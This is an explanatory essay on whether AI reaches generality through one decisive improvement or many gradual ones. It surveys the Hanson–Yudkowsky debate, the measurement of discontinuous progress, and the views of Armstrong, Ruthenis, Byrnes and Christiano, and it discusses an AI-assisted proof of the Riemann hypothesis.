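# Whether AI becomes general through one improvement or through many

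## The question and what would count as a jump

Most AI systems built before the 2020s did one thing. A chess program played chess, a translation program translated, and neither could learn the other's task. Researchers call such systems narrow, in contrast to a general intelligence, which could take on more or less any intellectual task, as people can. People have long disagreed about how a machine might go from narrow to general. Some expect a single improvement to produce most of the change, and others expect a long series of small ones. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a closely related question for half of 2008 on a blog they shared, and much of the later discussion grew out of their debate.

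*Another type of intelligence explosion* (2014), a short LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, distinguishes two ways an AI could suddenly improve. "Intelligence explosion" is the traditional name for a sudden rise of machine ability far beyond the human level. In the usual picture, an AI abruptly gets much better at something it already knows how to do, as when a chess program goes from club strength to beating every grandmaster. Armstrong called this a gain of aptitude. In a gain of function, a very capable but narrow AI suddenly acquires ability in other domains, as when the chess program begins to write passable letters.

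Armstrong separated them for a practical reason. A developer who fears a gain of aptitude can track the system's score at its main skill and see whether it shoots up. Tracking that score could miss a gain of function entirely, because the score need not change. The new abilities might not impress anyone either, since the system could still be worse at them than the average person. But a little competence elsewhere might be enough to make an extreme narrow ability dangerous, so Armstrong concluded that we can't ignore a narrow system that starts to show new abilities, even weak ones.

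A toy model from a slightly earlier post, Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), helps show why a little might be enough. Each mind has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. An even mind at (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, one at (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and a lopsided one at (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If all three take the same effort to build, the lopsided mind gives the most power for that effort. Armstrong assumed the equal effort and gave only reasons why it might hold, so the model isn't evidence that lopsided minds are the easiest route to power. But because the scores are multiplied, the lopsided mind gains more from improving a weak ability than from improving its strong one. Raising the strong ability from 95 to 100 lifts power only from 2,375 to 2,500, while then raising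 one of the weak abilities from 5 to 10 doubles it to 5,000.

Commenters on the August post disagreed. One suggested borrowing from software engineering by writing an easy test and a harder one for each of many domains and giving them to every AI periodically. A narrow system would fail even the easy tests outside its field, so passing one for the first time would be a signal. Another asked how to measure a gain in aptitude, and Armstrong could point only to some suggestions and an unpublished review. A third thought the worry was misplaced, arguing that a program that translates a thousand languages will not suddenly learn to build nuclear weapons, and that if it hurts people, it will do so the way a bulldozer with a brick on its accelerator does.

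A commenter also asked how hard it would be to get from that obsessive, single-minded machine to a general AI. Would it take a hundred gradual improvements, or could "just one right improvement in the right situation" be enough? The commenter imagined replacing the machine's one fixed goal with the goal of understanding everything and using that understanding to improve itself, and also argued from the universality of physical laws. The example is weak because it gives the machine a new goal without showing that the machine could achieve it, which was the point in question.

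### What might improve

Narrow competence here means high ability in one or a few domains with little ability to learn others. A chemist who knows no law is not narrow in this sense, because the chemist could learn it. Generality is the range of unfamiliar tasks that a system can learn or perform without a redesign. It comes in degrees, and even people are not fully general. Armstrong remarked that humans would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated computer program will do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that. This seems right, and it is a good reason to judge generality by the tasks that the world actually presents.

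The other two terms, architectural insight and content, come from the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street, Hanson wrote that the key issue is the size of the undiscovered insights about the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. An architectural insight in this sense requires a brain with a different structure, so ordinary humans could not adopt it. Hanson also excluded the plain advantages of running on silicon and having editable code, because every competing AI team has those. Content is the rest of what a mind has, its accumulated stock of specific knowledge and skills, such as the knowledge that castling early tends to protect the king. A way of learning that picked up chess, contract law and cookery equally well from examples would be a very large architectural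 insight. Anyone who expects a single improvement to make an AI general is assuming that at least one insight of about that size exists.

Whether a single improvement could make AI general depends on what general intelligence is made of. The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* sets out two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a fairly simple algorithm, not itself assembled from narrower ones, works well across all the domains that occur in the real world. It has to work efficiently, because random search will also solve any finite problem given enough time. The ensemble hypothesis is that no such algorithm exists, or all of them are hopelessly slow, and that broad competence consists of many specialised abilities, plus machinery to select, create and combine them.

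The hypotheses differ on whether learning one kind of task improves performance on another (transfer). If general intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at prediction in one domain should get better in many. If it is an ensemble, the system has to learn each domain separately to predict well in it.

A commenter objected that the essay did not distinguish between two kinds of ensemble. One has a fixed set of specialised abilities and can do little outside them. The other can build a new specialised ability for each new kind of task, and humans seem to lie somewhere between the two. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis mostly meant the second kind. This makes improvements harder to count, because one change to the machinery that builds abilities would help with every skill the system learned afterwards. The author replied that such a change would make new domains quicker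 to learn but would not raise accuracy in domains already learned. Even so, an ensemble leaves some room for a decisive improvement. A compact design does not guarantee one either, since a single algorithm might need a hundred refinements before it worked well.

### Giving a jump a size

People who disagree about whether progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) will jump need a way to measure jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, defines a jump, or discontinuity, as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement.

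Suppose a system's score on some test has been rising by 50 points a year and stands at 1,000. A year later, after one advance, it stands at 1,300. At the earlier rate it would have reached 1,050, so the advance put it 250 points above trend, a jump of five years' progress. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the same figure by converting the 300-point gain into six years of progress and subtracting the one year that passed.

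size of jump in years = (gain ÷ usual gain per year) − years that passed

The subtraction keeps overdue progress from counting as a jump. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes exactly the progress expected over that century all at once, the formula gives zero. The group calls a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at a hundred, so the five-year jump in the example would be neither.

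AI Impacts' own example of a jump comes from computer chess, where the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another. The group's 2018 page describes a jump in the top rating in 2007 worth "a bit over five years" of progress. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, reports a jump of four years in 2008. These look like two descriptions of one event. The top rating rose 303 points, from 2,935 at the end of 2007 to 3,238 a year later, after rising by about 57 points a year since 1984. The gain equals 5.3 years of progress at that rate, or 4.3 after subtracting the year it took.

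Some of the gain came from faster computers, not better software. The association began to use faster computers for some programs just as a new version of the leading program, Rybka, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points at around that time. If the faster computers account for all 120, Rybka's own contribution was roughly 180 points, or about two years above trend.

Whether something counts as a jump depends on judgements about where the earlier trend begins, whether it is a straight line or an exponential curve, and which measure to use. For some measures, a jump means nothing. In one of AI Impacts' examples, the world's stock of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns could jump because one rich person took an interest.

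Gains of function are hard to measure as jumps because they start from zero. A chess program that could not write letters had always scored zero at letter-writing, so its first passable letter represents infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts deals with steps from zero separately, because every new thing takes one. It suggests looking at a broader measure that already has a history, such as the capacity to turn resources into profit, which should also jump if the new ability is important. For generality itself, a natural choice would be the number of domains in which one system beats a novice, recorded each year. The periodic tests proposed under Armstrong's post would have supplied that record, without which claims of a jump are hard to assess. When people told AI Impacts that AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games by one method, was a leap in the variety of games a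 single system could play, it replied that it did not know whether anyone had been trying to improve on that measure before.

Definitions of a jump also differ. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) also counts a sudden change in the rate of progress. If the score that used to rise by 50 points a year begins to rise by 500, it gains about 42 points in the first month, less than it used to gain in a year, so a chart of the score would become steeper but show no sudden rise in level.

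### Number, speed and warning

How many improvements an AI needs to become general, how fast they come, and whether outsiders see them coming are separate questions. Arguments about AI often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

A company whose program reads chest X-rays could release forty changes a week for ten weeks, each adding one ordinary office task, such as checking an invoice or booking a train. The program could then do four hundred new things, though no single change was large. Many small steps can therefore add up in less than three months. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) describes something similar within a single skill. In 2014, image-making networks called GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones. Each paper improved a little on the one before and used more computing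 power, and no project leapt far ahead of the rest.

Suppose a laboratory works for thirty-five years on a chess program that can learn nothing else, and every idea fails. In the thirty-sixth year a student changes the learning rule, and within a week the program has learned bridge, bookkeeping and Portuguese. The change counts as one improvement, even though finding it took more than thirty-five years.

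The usual vocabulary obscures this. Writers on AI call the rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it the "takeoff", and for years many of them called a smooth takeoff "slow". Raemon's *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) complains that readers naturally take the word to mean more years. Smooth progress might well reach that point sooner, since AI that is useful early can help with AI research early, whereas in the sudden case it contributes little until near the end. Smooth progress could still take a long time if each improvement is hard to make.

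*Continuity Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes a true step from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. A slope gives warning because developers can study the systems in between, such as ones that reason generally within tight limits, and stop if they dislike what they find. A commenter asked what practical difference this makes if an AI climbs smoothly from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in twenty-four hours. The author replied that a developer who was watching could halt the training partway. That is true, but the developer would have to watch closely, recognise the moment and be willing to stop. The commenter doubted that competition would allow a pause even if the climb took two years.

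The slope also has to show up on something people are measuring. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. By its account, Yudkowsky grants that progress may look gradual in hindsight to someone who knows which measure to plot, but denies that it must look gradual at the time. This is close to Armstrong's problem with the chess score. A single large step also need not come as a surprise, because a laboratory might publish the idea a year before it can afford the computers to run it.

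The leading models of late 2026 can each translate, write software, prove theorems and explain a tenancy agreement, whereas Armstrong and the commenters had single-skill machines in mind. The abilities of these models are still uneven, and a model may fail at a task that looks easier than one it has just completed. For such a model, a gain of function would mean acquiring an ability missing from an already wide range, and to notice the gain, a developer would have to know beforehand which abilities were missing.

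## The case for one decisive improvement

People who expect a single improvement to make an AI general disagree about what it would be. The 2014 commenter suggested a new goal. Others have suggested a missing part, such as a memory that can keep growing, or a better way of learning.

Learning to pursue goals could more plausibly make a system general if the system already knows a great deal and lacks only the drive to use that knowledge. A new goal would not help a chess program, which can represent only a board and legal moves. Thane Ruthenis applied this idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). At the time, developers hardly trained these models to pursue goals, yet the models were very capable. Ruthenis argued that if someone found even a modest way to make a model pursue goals flexibly, the model would have far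 more computing power and training than it needed, and might pass the human level within a few steps of a single training run. Developers have since trained language models to carry out long tasks on their own, and the models have improved at this over many releases. This gradual progress counts against the simplest version of the idea, though Ruthenis could answer that the training has not yet produced the right kind of goal pursuit.

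The argument for memory starts from the fact that a language model's knowledge sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so whatever a model learns while working has to fit into the limited amount of text it can read at once. A year in a new field changes a person's brain, but a model with a year's worth of notes has to reread them every time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, said in February 2026 that a language model might well come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doubted that it could then play with the concept for months and build others on top of it without changing its weights.

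If that is all that language models lack, a reliable way to keep updating the weights could be the one improvement. One workaround is to let a million copies of a model work for a week and train the next model on what they learned, much as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes expects this to fail eventually, because the copies would learn their own mistakes along with everything else, then make more mistakes with greater confidence. The better the models can check their work, the less serious this problem must be. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check a business plan.

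### Six reasons to expect a better way of learning

*Debating Yudkowsky* describes how an AI could become general through one improvement in how it learns, and acquire its knowledge afterwards. Suppose that many insights into the architecture of thinking are still undiscovered and that one research team finds a powerful one. The team's AI might then search for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, and rebuild itself around each one it found until it was extraordinarily good at thinking in general. A powerful enough first insight could make it that good in one step. The AI would still know almost nothing about the world, but it would learn so fast that after a few weeks it would know more than everyone else put together.

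Hanson wrote this description of a view that he rejects. He also listed the six reasons that Yudkowsky gave in their 2011 debate for thinking that very powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered:

1. Human mental abilities share a strong common factor, the one that IQ tests measure.
2. Human reasoning fails in many specific ways.
3. Humans have completely dominated their chimpanzee relatives.
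4. Chimpanzees can't function as scientists in human society.
5. People invented science, which then allowed progress in many different fields.
6. Researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architectures and share little content.

Most of these can be read as signs that something general underlies particular skills. If people who are good with words also tend to be good with shapes and numbers, perhaps one mechanism contributes to all three skills. Hanson answered that the correlation has other possible causes. For example, people with different talents may tend to marry each other, or some brains may have a better supply of the chemical resources all brains need. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have a piece of brain architecture that other people lack.

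The failures of human reasoning suggest that a mind could reason better than ours, but they don't show that a new architecture is the way to build one. Hanson pointed out that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and cheaper computing would recover some of that accuracy without any new idea. The sixth reason is weaker still. Hanson replied that researchers on general intelligence were a small community, and that the far larger number of AI researchers who collected small insights had bet on a different approach.

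The invention of science is a better example, because one general method helped with chemistry, medicine and much else. But people adopted it with the brains they already had, so it isn't an architectural insight in Hanson's sense. He thought it appeared when societies grew large and connected enough to support it. Under a looser definition, the example might still support the case, since an AI could also gain from a general method that needed no new architecture. The two reasons about chimpanzees are the hardest to dismiss, but they depend on what separated humans from chimpanzees, which Hanson attributed to culture.

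### Generality as a yes-or-no property

Ruthenis argues, more ambitiously, that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't, and that generally intelligent systems work differently from all others. If so, one improvement would be decisive almost by definition, because some change has to be the one that makes a system general.

The main analogy comes from computing. A pocket calculator can add and multiply, but no sequence of key presses will make it play chess. A programmable computer can play chess, predict the weather or imitate the calculator. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that is almost Turing-complete cannot become so by running for longer. Ruthenis adds an analogy with probability theory, where a few simple requirements on consistent reasoning determine all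 the rules. The analogies suggest that an important mental ability could be all-or-nothing, and that there might be only one way to have it.

Ruthenis then argues that humans have such an ability. People can learn how a ball moves without following its atoms, and how a market behaves without following each trader, although the rules for the whole look nothing like the rules for the parts. Every mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to simplify like this. It can't know in advance what it will have to understand next, so it must be able to model anything. Some systems are too complicated to hold in one head, but Ruthenis attributes this to limited working memory, which pen and paper can supplement.

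In the comments, Ruthenis clarified that a general mind can form a concept of anything it meets and has a planning method that can use a new concept straight away. For example, suppose a person who has completely forgotten noughts and crosses is told the rules and given an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. They will probably notice that the centre square is worth having before they have played a single game in their head. A mind without such a planning method would have to discover this by trial and error.

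Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 lacked the ability, however impressive they looked. If you told one that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, it would answer 2. Ruthenis accepted that this is a kind of learning, but saw it as filling in a blank in a procedure the model already has. The model recognises a sum with a variable and substitutes the number. It can likewise recognise a type of equation, or a whole branch of mathematics, and fill in the details. Training has supplied so many of these procedures that a model can handle almost any request, but Ruthenis thought it could not make new ones.

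An AI might become general without any obvious outward change. The new component could start with very little computing power, or the system's older habits could override it most of the time. Ruthenis points out that humans with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they started civilisation. Such a delay would in principle give developers time to study the system while it was general but weak. They might not recognise its generality, though, because a new game that seems to test for it may closely resemble two games the system has already seen. Inventing a new field of science would be proof, but Ruthenis expects that only a dangerously capable AI could do that.

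This makes the theory hard to check. If a system of the old kind and a weak general system behave alike, we can learn little from ordinary successes and failures about which one we have. In 2023 Ruthenis could point out that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs and that their ideas felt stale. Although proving a theorem isn't the same as founding a field, that evidence is gone now that AI has proved famous conjectures.

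A commenter on the essay raised another problem with the comparison to Turing completeness, which is that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, yet in principle it could run a spreadsheet, though very slowly. If thinking is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995, and the remaining work would be the long search for good programs to run.

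The commenter's other example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that plans using every computable theory of its surroundings. It is about as general as anything could be, but no real computer can run it. Researchers have built cut-down versions, but the commenter knew of no improvement from them comparable to the gains from other changes. Similarly, one Turing-complete machine might find a decent chess move in a second while another takes a thousand years. The answer to the yes-or-no question is the same for both, but a chess player cares about the difference in speed, which engineers could close by repeatedly doubling the slower machine's speed.

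Ruthenis replied that the general component can't be both simple and efficient on small problems, because people would then have found it in the last century and used it in everything from calculators to sorting programs. On this view, it must become useful only when a system also has a complicated model of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb, which earlier systems lacked. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The last improvement could still be decisive, but only for a system that had already gone through many others. How general a system could be with practical resources would also still be a matter of degree, both before and after that improvement.

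### A simple core that language models lack

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence). His argument doesn't require generality to be all-or-nothing. He thinks language models lack this core and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a rather small genome and whose cortex he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times.

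To explain what the core would do, Byrnes compares three views of how AI will enter a new line of work, such as some branch of industrial design. Many economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit the AI to the task. Those who expect language models to become fully general say that other AIs will do that work. Byrnes thinks that no one will have to do it. A person can try an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and get much better at operating it within a few hours, without anyone having to redesign the person for the task. An AI with the core would learn in the same way, and one design would serve for every job.

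This is the strongest form of compact generality. Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive and relevant to general intelligence, superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. At the low end of his estimate, a single training run might produce both the first impressive result and superintelligence within the same week.

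He also expects the new AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that generation, took roughly 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2×10²². He thinks the training would take perhaps a couple of weeks with a handful of better chips.

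Getting from nothing to superintelligence may still take more than one idea. Byrnes expects the work up to the first impressive result to be long and difficult, and he put the arrival of the new kind of AI at "probably 5 to 25 years" away. On this view, most of the work comes before anyone outside the field notices. Outsiders would see an obscure method become general very quickly, though it may have needed many improvements, with the last few having the largest effect.

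The starting point of the 0 to 30 person-years also moves, because the new AI only counts as impressive if it does something existing AI can't, and language models keep getting better. A program that wrote a decent essay would have amazed people in 2020 but not in 2026. As language models improve, the new method has to be further along before the count starts, which leaves less work to do afterward. So the estimate could turn out to be right partly because the standard for "impressive" had risen. In that case the jump would also matter less than it sounds, because the world would already have very capable AI when it came.

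#### Why the rise would be sharp

Most people who expect a rapid rise think that AI will speed up AI research. Byrnes explains how his view differs with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

The usual argument is that improving AI will be hard and get harder, but the effort from AI researchers will grow even faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks that once someone has the right kind of AI, improving it will be easy, so ordinary effort by a small team would be enough. In his view, an AI that could do excellent AI research would speed up the last stage of progress, but it would be good at research because it already had a kind of competence that works in every field, so the important change would already have happened. He disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who has put more weight on self-improvement.

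Byrnes expects language models to behave differently because of how they learn. In the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its predictions then become its output. If people in the training data tend to follow one sentence with another, the model will too. It gains much human ability quickly this way. But Byrnes thinks the method is naturally limited to what humans already know, and that it is unclear how to take a model far beyond that.

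Byrnes argues that people don't learn that way. Someone who hears a sentence that makes no sense to them will usually say "huh?" and won't start repeating it. Children who grew up without any grammatical language have even invented one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do this. An AI that learned as people do would get no head start from human writing and would have to build up its abilities itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Byrnes infers that anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would have stopped it much earlier, before it could use language or do useful intellectual work. An AI of this kind that reaches human level should therefore surpass it with only a little more research and training.

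A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputed that last inference. Developers can nearly always combine learning by imitation with other kinds of learning, and they would have a strong reason to do so with a half-finished brain-like AI, because it would make the AI useful sooner. The AI would then appear at a lower level of ability and improve in public. The commenter also doubted that an AI with a simple core would take little work to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from the basic idea to the models of 2025 still took many years of research.

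#### Two objections and his replies

Byrnes argues that a much better kind of AI could still be undiscovered, even though it would be worth a fortune. He admits that valuable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, but he gives examples such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. In statistics, confusion about how to infer causes lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. His strongest argument is that the brain is evidence of something left to find, because no theory of the cortex has yet led to a program that can do what the cortex does.

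The suitcase example doesn't help much, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better AI. The brain is a stronger reason to think that another way of learning exists, but we can learn less from it about how much work will remain once someone has found the outline of that method.

The second objection is that an AI's natural advantages would take effect too early to cause a jump. An AI can run faster than a brain, use more computing power and copy itself. Developers could use these advantages to compensate for a mediocre design long before anyone had a good one, and capability would then rise smoothly. Byrnes answers that a smooth rise requires a bottleneck that leaves the AI good enough to impress people but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers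 did get stuck, he adds, they could draw on some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain.

The commenter's candidate was efficiency. The first brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match a top expert, and closing that gap could take years. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a large data centre would probably have an expensive version that automated much of AI research. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes answered the related claim that language models have improved through a long series of efficiency gains. He called it somewhat misleading, and said the true part comes from language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AI would not share.

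Whether the new AI would be so efficient is the point in dispute, so the note won't persuade anyone who doubts it. New methods in computing often start out wasteful and become efficient later, but Byrnes's figures depend on this one being efficient by the time anyone notices it. That could happen if researchers spend the years before then on small experiments and find the efficient version first.

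### What the Riemann hypothesis does to the argument

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, to show that people can fail for a very long time to find something they badly want. The hypothesis carried a prize of a million dollars. He added that the proof need not be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

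On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is a 17-million-line program in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

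The example still supports Byrnes's point that a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a quick discovery, since the hypothesis went unproved for 167 years even though a proof would have made anyone who found it rich and famous. It was also proved soon after companies began spending billions on AI. Byrnes had said that spending billions on the hypothesis itself might or might not have solved it. The companies were paying for general models and got the proof as a by-product, which is slight evidence that spending on that scale does lead to discoveries that are hard to find.

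So far, the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis looks more like a vast accumulation of content than an example of hidden simplicity. Written out in ordinary mathematics, it would take about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Alpöge has said that most of the length is probably unnecessary, so a short proof may yet come out of it.

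The proof is stronger evidence against the ceiling. A language model limited to what humans already know should not have been much help with a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. Yet *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge's account credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Progress was also quick. In August an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an advance on a related problem. At least in mathematics, the ceiling is either much higher than Byrnes suggested or does not exist.

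Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. But in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, language models might find the missing algorithm themselves. Byrnes had predicted that they would be only useful research tools in that search, like existing software libraries, which now seems an underestimate. But he also said he wasn't sure it mattered who found the new method, because the dangerous part would begin afterwards.

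None of this refutes his belief in a simple core. Even if a language model can do new mathematics after training on much of what people have written, there could still be an algorithm that gets as far with a thousandth of the computing. But the proof makes finding one seem less urgent. If language models can keep improving beyond human knowledge, generality may no longer require a new kind of AI, and one might arrive after many smaller steps have already transformed the world.

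In February 2026, months before the proof, Byrnes said that he should never have predicted a "plateau" for language models, since they might go on improving at many things while staying worse than people at others. He also admitted that their abilities would have surprised him if he'd had to guess beforehand. He kept the rest of his view, including the jump within a year or two and the opinion that it wouldn't need self-improvement. He also kept a demanding test for language models, which is whether millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new human data, would build up science and technology from nothing, as people did. Alpöge and Claude worked for months, with an expert choosing the direction and a library of human mathematics to draw on, so their proof doesn't show whether language models would pass that test. A more practical version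 would be to train a model on text with a whole field of knowledge removed and see whether it could rebuild the field.

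## The case for many gradual steps

The Riemann proof's reliance on earlier mathematics fits Hanson's view that minds are capable mostly because of what they know. He thinks that powerful insights into thinking in general are quite rare. He gave five reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky*:

1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and intelligence covers an extremely wide range of tasks.
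2. Whatever first set humans apart did not let them support a larger population straight away. It only made that ability grow faster.
3. Older AI researchers say that new architectures almost always rearrange old ones.
4. Doug Lenat, who built Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.
5. Most successes in AI come when computers get cheap enough to run old methods harder.

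The most important reason comes from research on economic and technical innovation, which suggests that an advance with many uses is rarer than one with a single use, and usually needs many small supporting advances before it does much good. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but airlines also needed better engines, metal bodies, radio and runways. An insight that improved all thinking at once would have about the widest scope possible, so Hanson expects such insights to be very rare. He adds that innovations come from many different users and builders, which makes it less likely that one team will find most of them.

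Hanson accepts that a few insights are large. He thinks their sizes follow something like a power law, with many small insights and few big ones. Whether most of the value is in the small ones or the big ones depends on how quickly insights get rarer as they get more valuable. Suppose an insight worth ten times as much is a hundred times rarer. For every insight worth 100 there would be 100 worth 10 and 10,000 worth 1, so the smallest ones together would be worth a hundred times as much as the big one. If an insight worth ten times as much is only five times rarer, there would be five worth 10 and 25 worth 1, and the big one would be worth more than the other thirty combined. Hanson's argument requires insights about thinking to follow the first pattern, and his evidence is that technology in general seems to follow it.

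Yudkowsky reads the history of flight differently. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than giving a failed plane four times the wingspan. Both descriptions are accurate, since powered flight began on a particular day and aircraft became useful over decades. Which one suits AI better depends on how useful a barely general machine would be. Yudkowsky also allowed for more than one insight. In the 2011 debate, he guessed that about ten separated the AI of the time from human level, though he thought one or two important ones might be enough.

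The second reason is the history of human population growth. If a new brain structure had suddenly made early humans much better at feeding themselves, their population should have jumped. Hanson says that it began to grow faster instead, and that farming and industry also sped up growth. He infers that all three changes mainly helped people spread innovations. This is evidence against a sudden jump in ability, but not against a sudden increase in the rate of progress, which some definitions also count as a jump.

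The third reason is weaker, because rearranging old parts can matter a great deal. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, relies on a component called attention that translation researchers were already using. The fifth reason has held up better over time. Hanson's example was Watson, an IBM program that won a television quiz in 2011 by combining many small contributions. A year later, a neural network called AlexNet easily won an image-recognition contest with methods that largely dated from the 1980s. Its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network.

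### Knowledge before architecture

Lenat concluded that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. A person who speaks Spanish will pick up Portuguese sooner than a person who speaks only Finnish, without having a better brain. Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project in which people entered facts about the world by hand, for instance by linking "Bob" to "engineer" with the relation "works as". Hanson admired Cyc but admitted in 2011 that it still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, the wrong content, or the wrong format.

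If Lenat was right, each fact an AI learned would make the next a little easier to learn, so its learning could speed up a lot without any decisive improvement. Hanson concluded that the broad abilities of future superintelligences will come mainly from vast content and computing power, and only in small part from architecture.

In the debate, he imagined giving some people better brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because it would have everything people have built up since they began to talk. The example depends heavily on the isolation. An AI with a better architecture could read our books, so a lack of accumulated knowledge would hold it back only if that knowledge took a long time to absorb. Within months, language models now take in a large part of what people have written. They miss what nobody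 wrote down, such as how a particular factory keeps its oldest machine running, and that may be much slower to learn.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's 2018 argument for gradual progress has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. The second is that a slightly worse version of something extremely valuable is still extremely valuable, so it will start to change the world before the better version arrives. For example, if a laboratory could build a machine in 2030 that did all office work, some laboratory could probably have built one in 2029 that did most of it and needed help with the rest. The argument does not depend on how many parts intelligence has. Christiano said that Hanson's claims about messy systems with lots of parts were irrelevant to it, and that he disagreed with many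 of them.

This argument holds even if a simple general algorithm exists, since people would probably find a clumsy form of it first. Christiano thought the historical record strongly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He gave much the same answer to several arguments for a jump. He argued that before anyone suddenly trains a much larger model, someone else will have trained a medium-sized one, and that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. Still, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

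The argument also holds only if people are looking for the improvement. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took little evolutionary time and had enormous effects. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them far better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions. AI companies want useful machines and are unlikely to leave such an easy gain unused for long.

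Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He agreed that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people are aiming for it, as they already were with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But he did not think this showed that something nearly as good as a general AI would come first. Christiano's reply is most convincing for abilities that companies already want and measure. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, as with the gains of function that worried Armstrong, there may be no worse version that anyone was trying to sell.

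#### Measuring a slow takeoff

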